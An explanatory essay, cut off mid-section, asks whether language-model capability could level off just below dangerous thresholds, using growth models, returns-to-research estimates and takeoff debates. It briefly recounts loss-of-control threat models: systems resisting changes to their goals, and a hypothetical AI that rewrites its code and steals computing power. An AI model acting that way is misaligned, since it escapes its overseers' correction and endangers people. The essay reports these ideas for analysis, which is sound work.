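# Could Large Language Models Approach Dangerous Capability Without Ever Reaching It?

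## The claim and what it requires

Large language models are AI systems that learn to predict text and then, with further training, to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Successive generations have become more capable, and researchers disagree about where this leads. One hopeful answer is that the models' capability will rise ever more slowly towards a ceiling just below the level at which they become dangerous. That ceiling would be an asymptote, a value that a curve gets ever closer to without reaching it.

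The claim is appealing because, if it were true, people would get most of the benefits of advanced AI. A model that can almost design a pathogen is presumably very good at ordinary biology. Nobody would have to work out how to control machines far more capable than their makers, either, because this technology would never produce them.

The idea of a low ceiling is older than language models. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) described machines that would be "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and other work that takes a little intelligence and an immense memory. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the results would look uninspired beside the work of gifted humans. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, and guessed that machines able to set off an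 explosive development in science would arrive in 1978. The date was badly wrong, which is some reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction.

### Three claims in one

Write C(t) for the capability of the best large language model at time t, C\* for the capability ceiling (the highest level such models would ever reach), and D for the danger threshold, the level at which a system could cause or enable catastrophic harm. The hypothesis then combines three claims:

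1. There is a ceiling: C(t) never exceeds some C\*.
2. The ceiling lies below the danger threshold: C\* < D.
3. Capability comes close to the threshold: D − C\* is small, and C(t) gets most of the way to C\*.

Evidence for the first claim barely supports the second, because language models could have a ceiling that sits far above D. Safety would follow from the second claim, and usefulness from the third. But the third also makes the three claims together harder to believe, because the ceiling must then fall within a narrow band. The ceiling's position depends on things like training data, algorithms and chips, while the threshold's depends on virology, how quickly companies patch their software and how well hospitals prepare. These factors have little to do with one another, so a ceiling just under the threshold would mostly be luck.

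One decent reason to expect more than luck is that language models learn largely from human writing, so their capability might level off near that of human experts, and societies already have defences against hostile human experts. But the owner of an expert-level AI system can run many copies of it, quickly and without rest. C(t) therefore has to include what many copies can do together, and that total might not stay below D even if the ability of a single copy levels off.

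The hypothesis also covers only language models. A different kind of AI could have a higher ceiling, and language models might help invent it.

### What "dangerous" can mean

D is really several thresholds, one for each kind of catastrophic harm. A model might guide someone without training through making a biological or chemical weapon. It might find and exploit software flaws well enough to disable a power grid. It might do AI research well enough to build its own successors. Or people might lose control of it, so that it pursues aims of its own and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. The hypothesis implies safety only if the ceiling lies below the lowest of these thresholds. The thresholds also move. Better-patched software, for instance, raises the one for cyberattack. The thresholds that AI companies set for their own models are at best estimates of the real ones.

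Automated AI research is the least obvious danger on this list, since research by itself hurts nobody. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives several reasons to worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does better research. It would probably speed up the development of powerful systems more than it sped up safety research or public understanding. A single system with bad aims could corrupt all its successors. Jumps between releases would get larger, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful AI. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a much bigger lead in capability. Ord points out that these risks don't require an unusual pattern of growth, since a decade of progress would arrive every year if AI merely made research ten times faster.

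This threshold matters most for the ceiling hypothesis because crossing it could move the ceiling. Language models that had stalled might still be good enough at research to find a design that does not stall. In 1962, Good raised a similar possibility about human researchers, suggesting that the ceiling for machines might last only until specially bred human geniuses worked on the problem.

The argument for loss of control is more abstract. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) summarises it in two steps. First, a very capable system could have almost any goal, since skill at reaching goals does not determine which goals a system has. Second, almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire energy and materials and to prevent changes to its goals. It is much less clear how capable a system must be before this becomes a practical problem, so the threshold for loss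 of control is probably the hardest of the four to place.

### Three curves that start out alike

Most of the debate is about the shape of C(t), and three shapes come up often. In each formula, C₀ is the starting level.

- **Exponential growth** has a constant percentage rate g, so doubling times stay equal: C(t) = C₀e^(gt).
- **Logistic growth** starts out almost exponential and flattens towards a ceiling: C(t) = C\* / (1 + (C\*/C₀ − 1)e^(−gt)). Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing, comes at half the ceiling.
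- **Hyperbolic growth** has a percentage rate that itself rises, so doubling times shrink: C(t) = C₀ / (1 − t/T). The formula goes to infinity at time T.

The table shows one example of each. All three start at 100 and initially grow 10% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 500, so its g must be 0.125 to match the initial growth rate of the other two. The hyperbolic curve has T = 10 years.

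| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 122 | 122 | 125 |
| 3 | 133 | 135 | 143 |
| 5 | 159 | 165 | 200 |
| 8 | 202 | 223 | 500 |
| 9 | 218 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 376 | 739 | no value |
| 40 | 487 | 5,460 | no value |

After two years the three curves are within 3% of one another, a difference far too small for any measure of AI capability to detect. The logistic and exponential curves are still only about 4% apart after five years. The logistic curve keeps speeding up like the others until its inflection point in year 11. Fast growth today is therefore equally weak evidence for and against a ceiling, and someone who believes in a ceiling generally needs a reason other than the curve itself.

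Although the hyperbolic formula goes to infinity, Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes capability will really become infinite. They do believe that a hyperbola could fit a substantial stretch of the growth in capability before it starts to follow a different pattern.

### Fast and gradual takeoff

The main rival to the ceiling hypothesis also goes back to Good. Three years after the essay with the 1978 guess, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good also wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean this simply as a warning.

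Yudkowsky turned Good's argument into a question about returns: if an AI system puts its thinking ability into improving its thinking ability, how much does it get back? Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nuclear pile, in which everything depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came with a delay. With the same k for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not claim that AI resembles uranium, but uses k as a label for three positions:

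- **Fizzle (k below 1).** The number of possibilities to search grows exponentially in most hard problems, so each further gain costs vastly more computing than the last, and self-improvement soon peters out.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI gradually takes over more of the world's intellectual work, and growth speeds up with it. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted a world economy that would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year.
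- **Explosion (k well above 1).** Humans invented farming, science and computers without ever being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could put its gains straight back into better software and more hardware, so its growth should be much steeper than anything in human history.

In Yudkowsky's illustration of the third case, an AI system rewrites its own code and buys or steals computing power. By the time the quick improvements run out, it can design proteins, order them from laboratories by email and use them to build molecular factories.

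The fizzle is the closest of these to the ceiling hypothesis, but it is a claim about the returns to self-improvement and leaves open how high capability gets. In Yudkowsky's own sketch of a fizzle, engineers can build machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the machines are not worth what they cost. A world with such machines is not obviously below the danger threshold.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified possible takeoffs by duration. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a slow takeoff in his scheme lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Many people now use "fast takeoff" more loosely, for any rise from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it within months or less. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter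 on the subject, describes a key point in the process, the "crossover", after which the AI system itself supplies most of the inputs to its further improvement.

The gradual view has a more testable definition. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Paul Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. He reasons that weaker AI systems will already have transformed the world by the time very powerful ones arrive. Even doubling in four years would be fast, since it means growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's current rate. AI Impacts checked Christiano's pattern against estimates of world output since prehistory and found two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC. One coincides with the beginnings of agriculture. The record mildly supports the gradual view, although there is very little data for those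 millennia, and the invention of farming may be a relevant precedent for advanced AI.

Both camps expect C(t) to pass D but disagree about how much warning people would get. The gradual view is easy to confuse with the ceiling hypothesis because, until the climb continued, a slow climb towards D would look much like a levelling-off just below it.

Doubts about an explosion are common even among people who study it. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord thought that recursive self-improvement probably won't set one off, with some stress on the "probably". The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) argues that gains over a few generations of self-improving systems do not show that progress will keep accelerating, since diminishing returns, limited computing power and the increasing resources needed to check results could all slow it. These are good reasons to doubt a fast takeoff,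 but not to expect a ceiling below D, because steady growth would also reach D.

### Where the ceiling lies

The fast-takeoff view also does not depend on unlimited growth. According to Ord, people who study these feedback loops generally expect capability to level off eventually. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies, accepts that intelligence has physical limits but says they "easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system".

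*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates how much room for progress is left in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), better chips about 6, and more chips about 5 using energy captured on Earth. The total is roughly 23, or 32 if solar power in space could capture the sun's entire output. Forethought presents these figures as rough. The software estimate rests on a comparison with how efficiently the human brain learns, plus a guess about how far engineers could improve on the brain. The figures are also physical limits, and progress could slow long before reaching them.

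The first of the three claims is mostly agreed, so the dispute is about the second. Ord's list of possible ceilings includes limits on intelligence itself and on the intelligence that a solar system's resources could support, but these are very unlikely to sit just below the level of a dangerous machine. A case for the ceiling hypothesis therefore has to rest on the more mundane limits. The best possible neural network might be well short of the best possible algorithm, the available training data might leave out too much, or the system that starts the process might have a flaw that stops it early.

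### Capability has no natural scale

C(t) cannot be measured directly, although the discussion so far has treated it as if it could. Most AI tests rank models quite well, but they do not show how much better one model is than another. A student who gets six answers out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but this does not mean the first student is 50% better. The shape of a capability curve depends on the size of the differences between models.

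The table shows four generations of an imaginary model, tested on short tasks. The last column gives the chance of finishing a job of 1,000 such tasks, assuming that errors are independent and that any single error ruins the job.

| Generation | Tasks done correctly | Tasks per failure | Chance of finishing a 1,000-task job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 99% | 100 | 0.004% |
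| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 10,000 | 90% |

On the first scale, progress is asymptotic. The gains shrink from 9 percentage points to 0.9 to 0.09, and the score approaches 100% without reaching it. On the second scale, the same models improve tenfold every generation, which is exponential growth. The last column poses the biggest problem for the ceiling hypothesis. Between the second and fourth generations, the long job goes from hopeless to routine while the percentage score barely changes. If the long job were a cyberattack, the models would have crossed the danger threshold during that period of little change in the score.

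A post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, plots the strength of chess programs from the 1980s onwards in Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially, which the post treats as a sign of sharply diminishing returns. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Ord notes that one could just as well say chess programs have improved exponentially, measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

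Broader measures of AI have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, but the size of its steps depends on an assumption about how ability translates into benchmark results. The evaluator METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured in skilled-human working time. Its units are real hours, but Ord compares it to the time between failures and argues that it could go to infinity while the model still lacked important human skills, such as learning continuously on the job. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the problem of scale among the objections to an intelligence explosion, since growth that looks exponential on one measure can look linear on another. The same objection applies to inferring a ceiling from a flattening benchmark.

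Stretching or squeezing the ability scale doesn't change whether C\* lies below D, because that depends only on order. Nor does it change whether a ceiling exists, provided "ceiling" means a conceivable level of ability that no language model ever attains. But "close to the threshold" has no fixed meaning on a scale that can be stretched, so the distance has to be measured in something with its own units, such as months of progress, the cost of the extra computing power, or the number of steps in an attack that still need a human expert.

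## Models of whether self-improving AI levels off

The early part of a growth curve reveals little about where it ends, so people on both sides have built theoretical models. They specify how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one, then work out where the process leads. These models are mainly useful for showing which assumptions a conclusion depends on. None of the models below includes the danger threshold D, so even a proof that capability has a ceiling would not show that the ceiling is below D.

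### Gains that keep shrinking

The simplest argument for a ceiling, from the computer scientist Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), is that an AI system could improve itself infinitely many times and still never pass a fixed limit. Suppose the first version has a capability of 1, the next adds 1/2, the one after that adds 1/4, and so on. After n versions the total is 2 − (1/2)^(n−1), which converges to 2 without ever reaching it.

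The limit depends on how fast the gains shrink, so convergence alone doesn't determine how high it is. If each gain is a fraction q of the one before, the total approaches 1/(1 − q) times the first gain. That is 2 times the first gain when q is 0.5, 10 times when q is 0.9, and 100 times when q is 0.99.

Gains can also shrink toward zero while their total grows without limit. In the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., the terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2. So do the next four terms, and the next eight after those. The pattern continues with blocks of 16, 32 and so on, so the total eventually passes any number.

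| Version | Total if each gain is half the last | Total if the nth gain is 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 5.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 14.39 |

After three versions the totals are only 5% apart, and in both columns every gain has been smaller than the one before. Shrinking gains from AI research therefore don't show that progress is heading for a limit. But the right-hand total has only reached 14 after a million versions, so growth without a limit can be so slow that a limit would hardly make a difference.

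Counting versions also leaves out how long each one takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives an example in which the nth version adds only 1/n to capability but takes 1/n^1.01 units of time. If the first version takes a year, infinitely many versions fit into about 101 years, and capability is infinite by then. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time per version could shrink towards zero, so the example is more a mathematical curiosity than a forecast. If every version takes at least some minimum time, capability stays finite at every date, although it can still grow faster than exponentially.

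The philosopher David Chalmers discussed diminishing returns as an obstacle to an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His argument for an explosion depends on a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain in intelligence produced only a 5% gain in design ability, the next gain in intelligence would be smaller, and intelligence might level off. Chalmers replied that small differences between human designers seem to have had huge effects, giving the example of Alan Turing, who could design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. He also thought that modest gains in intelligence, combined with large gains in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion.

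The Turing example is not strong evidence, because a breakthrough in an unexplored field is a poor guide to returns in a crowded one. The thesis is also weaker than it sounds. The forum post *Why AI may not foom* turns it into an equation, which shows that exact proportionality gives steady exponential growth, with neither a ceiling nor an explosion.

### The standard growth model

Economists model diminishing returns more carefully, with an approach that goes back to Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, in which ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) applies this approach to a world where AI does all AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed. The outcome then depends almost entirely on the returns parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each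 doubling of cumulative research effort.

Write S for the level of AI software and R for all the research done so far, in units where both start at 1. A doubling of S means either that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or that the researchers have improved enough to get as much done as twice as many would. The derivation takes four steps:

1. By the definition of r, software grows as a power of cumulative research: S = R^r.
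2. AI does all the research, so the research done per unit of time is proportional to S. With a suitable unit of time, dR/dt = S.
3. Differentiating the equation in step 1 gives dS/dt = r·R^(r−1)·dR/dt = r·R^(r−1)·S.
4. Since R = S^(1/r), this becomes dS/dt = r·S^(2−1/r).

Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate, r·S^(1−1/r). When r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so this rate rises as software improves. When r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. When r is below 1, the rate falls as software improves.

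Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so a single AI researcher needs two months. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the growing workforce needs 3 months and then 4.5, so progress slows down. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the times are 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, which add up to eight months. This is another convergent series, but because it adds up waiting times, it leads to an explosion.

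With r below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the total waiting time has no limit. But the solution of the equation, S = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(r/(1−r)), still passes any level if t is large enough, so diminishing returns alone do not produce an asymptote.

But they can produce something very much like one. The next table shows how long software would take to improve about a thousandfold (ten doublings) if the first doubling takes a month.

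| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.0 | about 220,000 years |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

At 0.3, growth has no theoretical ceiling, but in practice it levels off. At 0.7, growth slows but remains fast. Eth and Davidson calculate that software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, which they say is very roughly comparable to the current pace of AI progress, including gains from new chips. This would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

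Growth that isn't exponential doesn't necessarily level off. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* lists five constraints on AI, including computing power and data, and correctly argues that any one of them is enough to stop exponential growth. It then concludes that growth will be logistic, with an upper limit around the level of a very intelligent human who remembers everything humanity knows. But growth with r at 0.7 isn't exponential either, and it has no upper limit.

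To get a real asymptote, the modeller has to add a maximum. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, does this by making research productivity fall as (1 − x/X)^β, where x is capability, X is the frontier of the current research paradigm and β sets how steeply productivity falls. Productivity is zero at X, so any self-amplifying growth must end before capability reaches X. Burtsev assumes this ceiling rather than deriving it, and warns against treating X as final, since a scientific advance could move it.

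Eth and Davidson argue that r has to fall eventually, because a given set of chips can run only a finite number of different algorithms, and one of those must be the best. They say r could fall well before any physical limit, and find it unclear whether limits would start to matter before enormous progress had taken place. Forethought roughly estimates that software could improve by 12 orders of magnitude, or about 40 doublings. If the first doubling took one month and r stayed at 1.2, all 40 would take about nine months. If r stayed at 0.7, only about 15 would happen in 20 years, so with r below 1 the slowdown would matter long before any physical limit did.

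### How fast research gets harder

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs very strong evidence, and that we should instead expect growth to slow because good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run short. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains on tasks such as chess.

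The chess argument has the problem with Elo ratings described earlier. The argument that ideas get harder to find is better, but it depends on how much harder they get. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about 20 times in the same period, which puts r for chips at around 5. If chips had been doing the research, progress would have accelerated even though ideas got much harder to find.

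Thorstad's target is also an explosion far beyond human intelligence, so these arguments leave room for a moderate climb past D.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r for AI by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. It assumes that efficiency triples every year, meaning that the same capability needs a third as much training compute as the year before. Research inputs, which are staff and computing power for experiments, have also roughly tripled each year. The estimate of r is therefore about 1, the boundary between progress speeding up and slowing down.

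The value of r is very uncertain. The efficiency estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to tenfold for the whole development process. If inputs triple each year in both cases, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1. The inputs are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues effectively leave out the computing power that AI coding agents use in research, because companies don't publish its share of spending. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this compute would make inputs grow faster and lower r. Using older data from several areas of computer science, Eth and Davidson concluded that r is probably above 1.

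Such estimates may also be too high because many new algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning they help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each input, might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one that is 100,000 times larger. If companies discover it while their models are small and then scale up, they will measure a large gain, but much of it will have come from the extra chips, and an explosion driven by software alone would add few of those.

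Davidson expects the correction to be small, because companies probably compare one year's model with the next, and training runs don't grow much in between. In another made-up example, last year's methods would need 10^26 arithmetic operations to match a new model that took 3 × 10^25, so efficiency seems to have roughly tripled. With training compute held at last year's level, the gain is only 2.5-fold. If r is really 2, a correction of this size hardly matters. But if research inputs triple every year, the correction in this example lowers r from 1.1 to 0.8, which means progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

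### Experiments, training runs and weak links

The compute-bottleneck objection is that a million automated researchers would still need computers to test their ideas. In its strictest version, researchers and computing power are useful only in fixed proportions, so once computing power runs short, extra AI researchers achieve nothing. Research effort per month then stays constant however good the software gets.

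A bottleneck that caps the speed of research would prevent an explosion. With r at 1 and a first doubling of one month, the tenth doubling would take about 43 years. But cumulative research would still grow linearly, so software would grow as t^r, which has no limit.

It is unclear how strict the bottleneck is in practice. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from leading AI companies to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. The two look like substitutes if useful experiments can stay the same size, but if experiments have to grow with the largest models, extra researchers are of little use without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need in the past, so a fixed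 stock of chips could support more of them over time. This helps only if small experiments remain informative, which scale-dependent algorithms put in doubt.

If AI also improves chips and raises economic output, the bottleneck may loosen. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds these feedback loops to the standard model. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity (infinite output in the model's equations) within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this as long as automation spreads quickly enough, but nobody knows whether it would in the real economy.

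Training time sets another limit. An improvement helps with further research only once it is built into a working successor, which takes months. In Burtsev's model, if every improvement leads to two more and the cycle takes six months, the effect can at most double every six months, no matter how many chips the company buys. That rules out a takeoff in days unless the cycle gets much shorter, but still allows one in a few years.

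Only one kind of bottleneck in this literature produces an asymptote without an assumed maximum for the whole system. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary parts, where AI can improve only one. Suppose each part uses half of the computing. As AI reduces the computing that its part needs, the total approaches half of what it was, so overall efficiency can at most double. The early gains could look self-sustaining and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. The blog post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* likewise warns that the feedback loop "could easily peter out".

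This weak-link model is the best theoretical support for the ceiling hypothesis. But it keeps C below D for good only if AI never learns to help with some part of AI development and human researchers also stop improving that part. A skill that is harder to check, such as choosing which new architecture to pursue, might be a weak link for some years, but it is difficult to see why it would remain one permanently.

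Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI might improve quickly at work that a computer can check, but only slowly at everything else. This could keep AI from transforming most jobs, but it is less reassuring about danger, since a computer can also check whether a cyberattack works.

### Naam's case against an explosion

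Together, these forces determine the strength of the feedback loop, which Cunningham and colleagues measure using the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their calibration, growth sustains itself if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. With r at 1, that research makes algorithms 15% more efficient, which raises the index by about one more point. A rough calculation from engineers' reported productivity gives a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Each point therefore currently leads to about 0.6 of another point, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself, though they see signs that it is getting stronger.

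Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, thinks the shortfall is much larger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) uses the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published that essay in September, summarises Naam's other arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). Naam argues that AI can automate only short chunks of the research process, and that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before. He also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money, and that there is no sign yet that progress is accelerating.

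The model of Cunningham and colleagues shows one way a gap of this size can arise. They cite older estimates implying that one point on the index is equivalent to having roughly 15 to 30% more AI researchers. If AI labour accounts for 10% of research spending, a one-point rise adds only 1.5 to 3% to total research effort, and the required 15% is 5 to 10 times that. The 10% is illustrative, because the companies haven't published the true share.

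The same arithmetic gives the best answer to Naam. If AI labour made up all of the research effort, one point would add 15 to 30%, which is at or above the threshold. The loop is weak today largely because people and experiments still do so much of the work, and an explosion is supposed to start after AI has taken over the people's share. AI labour won't reach 100% of spending, because experiments will still need chips, but a measurement made while AI only assists researchers can't settle what would happen once it replaces them.

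Later evidence also counts against Naam's claim that progress is not accelerating. According to Smith, METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up and guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who doubt that an explosion is likely, also find that progress is accelerating, although each unit of progress now takes more resources than the last.

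In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) offers a reason to expect the loop to strengthen quickly. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from poor to superhuman in a few years, because computers can check the results in both. For example, a computer can measure a model's error on text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that finding measures that AI can't game is most of the work. Patel replied that real breakthroughs tend to improve results on many measures at once, as when an architecture designed for translation turned out to be good at generating images. This makes it plausible that AI will take over much of AI research, but progress could still level off after that, because the argument doesn't show that r is above 1.

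The economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped develop the loop model, take an intermediate view. In a note for METR (2026), they list shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration could fade. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Even if Naam is entirely right, that lends very little support to the ceiling hypothesis, because he still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". Smith is undecided about an intelligence explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way.

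### The chain-reaction argument

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile also supports a warning that smooth progress in AI could have abrupt consequences. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that as engineers add uranium to a pile, the number of new neutrons per neutron rises smoothly from just below one to just above it. The individual neutrons don't change, but a reaction that would have died out below one runs away once the number passes it.

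The essay's other example is the human brain, which has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. Of the two species, only humans have been to the moon. The essay concludes that there is probably at least one threshold in intelligence, and that nobody knows how far AI is from it.

The nuclear half of the argument holds up fairly well, because AI research has a quantity that works like the neutron count. Burtsev calls it a reproduction number, which is the boost an improvement gives to further research divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If one unit of progress makes AI boost research by 30% while the next unit becomes 20% harder to achieve, the number is 1.5 and improvements amplify. The point where the number passes 1 need not correspond to any particular level of capability, and it need not be visible at the time, because amplification just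 above 1 starts slowly. Fast progress doesn't prove that the number has passed 1, because a company can also speed up by buying more chips.

Burtsev also shows that companies can cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. For example, three companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work. If each also passes on improvements worth 0.2 to each of the others, through publications or departing staff, the industry's reproduction number is 1.1.

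The brain example is much weaker. Human abilities depend on language and on knowledge built up over many generations, and today's AI systems had some of both from the start. According to the essay itself, whatever made the difference for humans may not be a threshold for AI.

People also understand nuclear reactions much better than they understand self-improving AI. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk, begins with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. They could calculate that it would not, with a margin of safety, because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood. AI has no such laws, and estimates of r run from 0.4 to 2.1, so nobody can calculate that a runaway reaction will happen, or that there is a margin of safety.

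The analogy also describes how fast AI improves, not how capable it eventually becomes. A chain reaction ends when the fuel runs out or blows itself apart, and the neutron count alone isn't enough to predict how much energy the reaction will have released by then. Similarly, AI with a reproduction number above 1 could still stop improving before it reaches D.

A number below 1 also does not show that AI will stay under D. A pile at 0.9 with a steady outside source of neutrons settles at ten times the level that the source alone would produce, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... adds up to 10. With the rough figure of 0.6 for AI, each improvement from outside the loop eventually grows to about two and a half times its original size. This is Walsh's convergent series, which would imply a ceiling if the outside source were a one-time input. But the source is the chips, staff and data that companies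 keep adding, and their supply has been growing exponentially. A weak loop multiplies that growth, so progress would slow sharply only if the growth in supply did.

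## Arguments and precedents on where a ceiling would lie

The growth models do not determine whether a ceiling would lie below the danger threshold D. People who expect a low ceiling usually base their argument on how language models learn or on how hard the world's problems are.

### Learning from human text

The most common argument is that a model trained to imitate human writing can't know more than the people who wrote it.

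Yudkowsky has objected that predicting text can take more skill than writing it. Suppose a biologist runs an experiment and writes that 37% of the cells died. The biologist only has to read the number off an instrument, but predicting it from a description of the experiment takes an understanding of the cells that the biologist may not have. Training therefore keeps rewarding a model for improving long after it writes as well as a person. The model may not improve that far, though, because the text may not contain enough information to work out the answer.

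Imitators can also outperform the people they imitate by averaging out their mistakes. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, mentions research in which language models learned chess only from the games of weak players, then played better than anyone did in those games. A likely explanation is that weak players blunder in different places, so the most common move is usually better than a typical player's move. Suppose there are two plausible moves, and each player independently has a 60% chance of picking the better one. A majority vote of 11 players picks it 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 players picks it 98% of the time. But if most players share a misconception, so that each has only a 40% chance, the vote of 101 players picks the better move just 2% of the time. So pure imitation probably has a ceiling somewhat above the individuals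 who wrote the text.

Today's models do more than imitate, however. After the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its r1 model by giving an earlier model hard problems and training it to do more of whatever had led to right answers. A solution that no human has thought of earns the same reward as a familiar one, so the reward doesn't limit the model to human level. The method needs problems whose answers can be checked by a person or, preferably, a computer.

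Open problems in mathematics offer a clean test of the human-knowledge ceiling, because their solutions are by definition missing from human writing. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly prime numbers occur. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. Scott Aaronson (2026) titled a blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, an ironic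 reference to a 2021 label for language models as machines that merely remix their training text.

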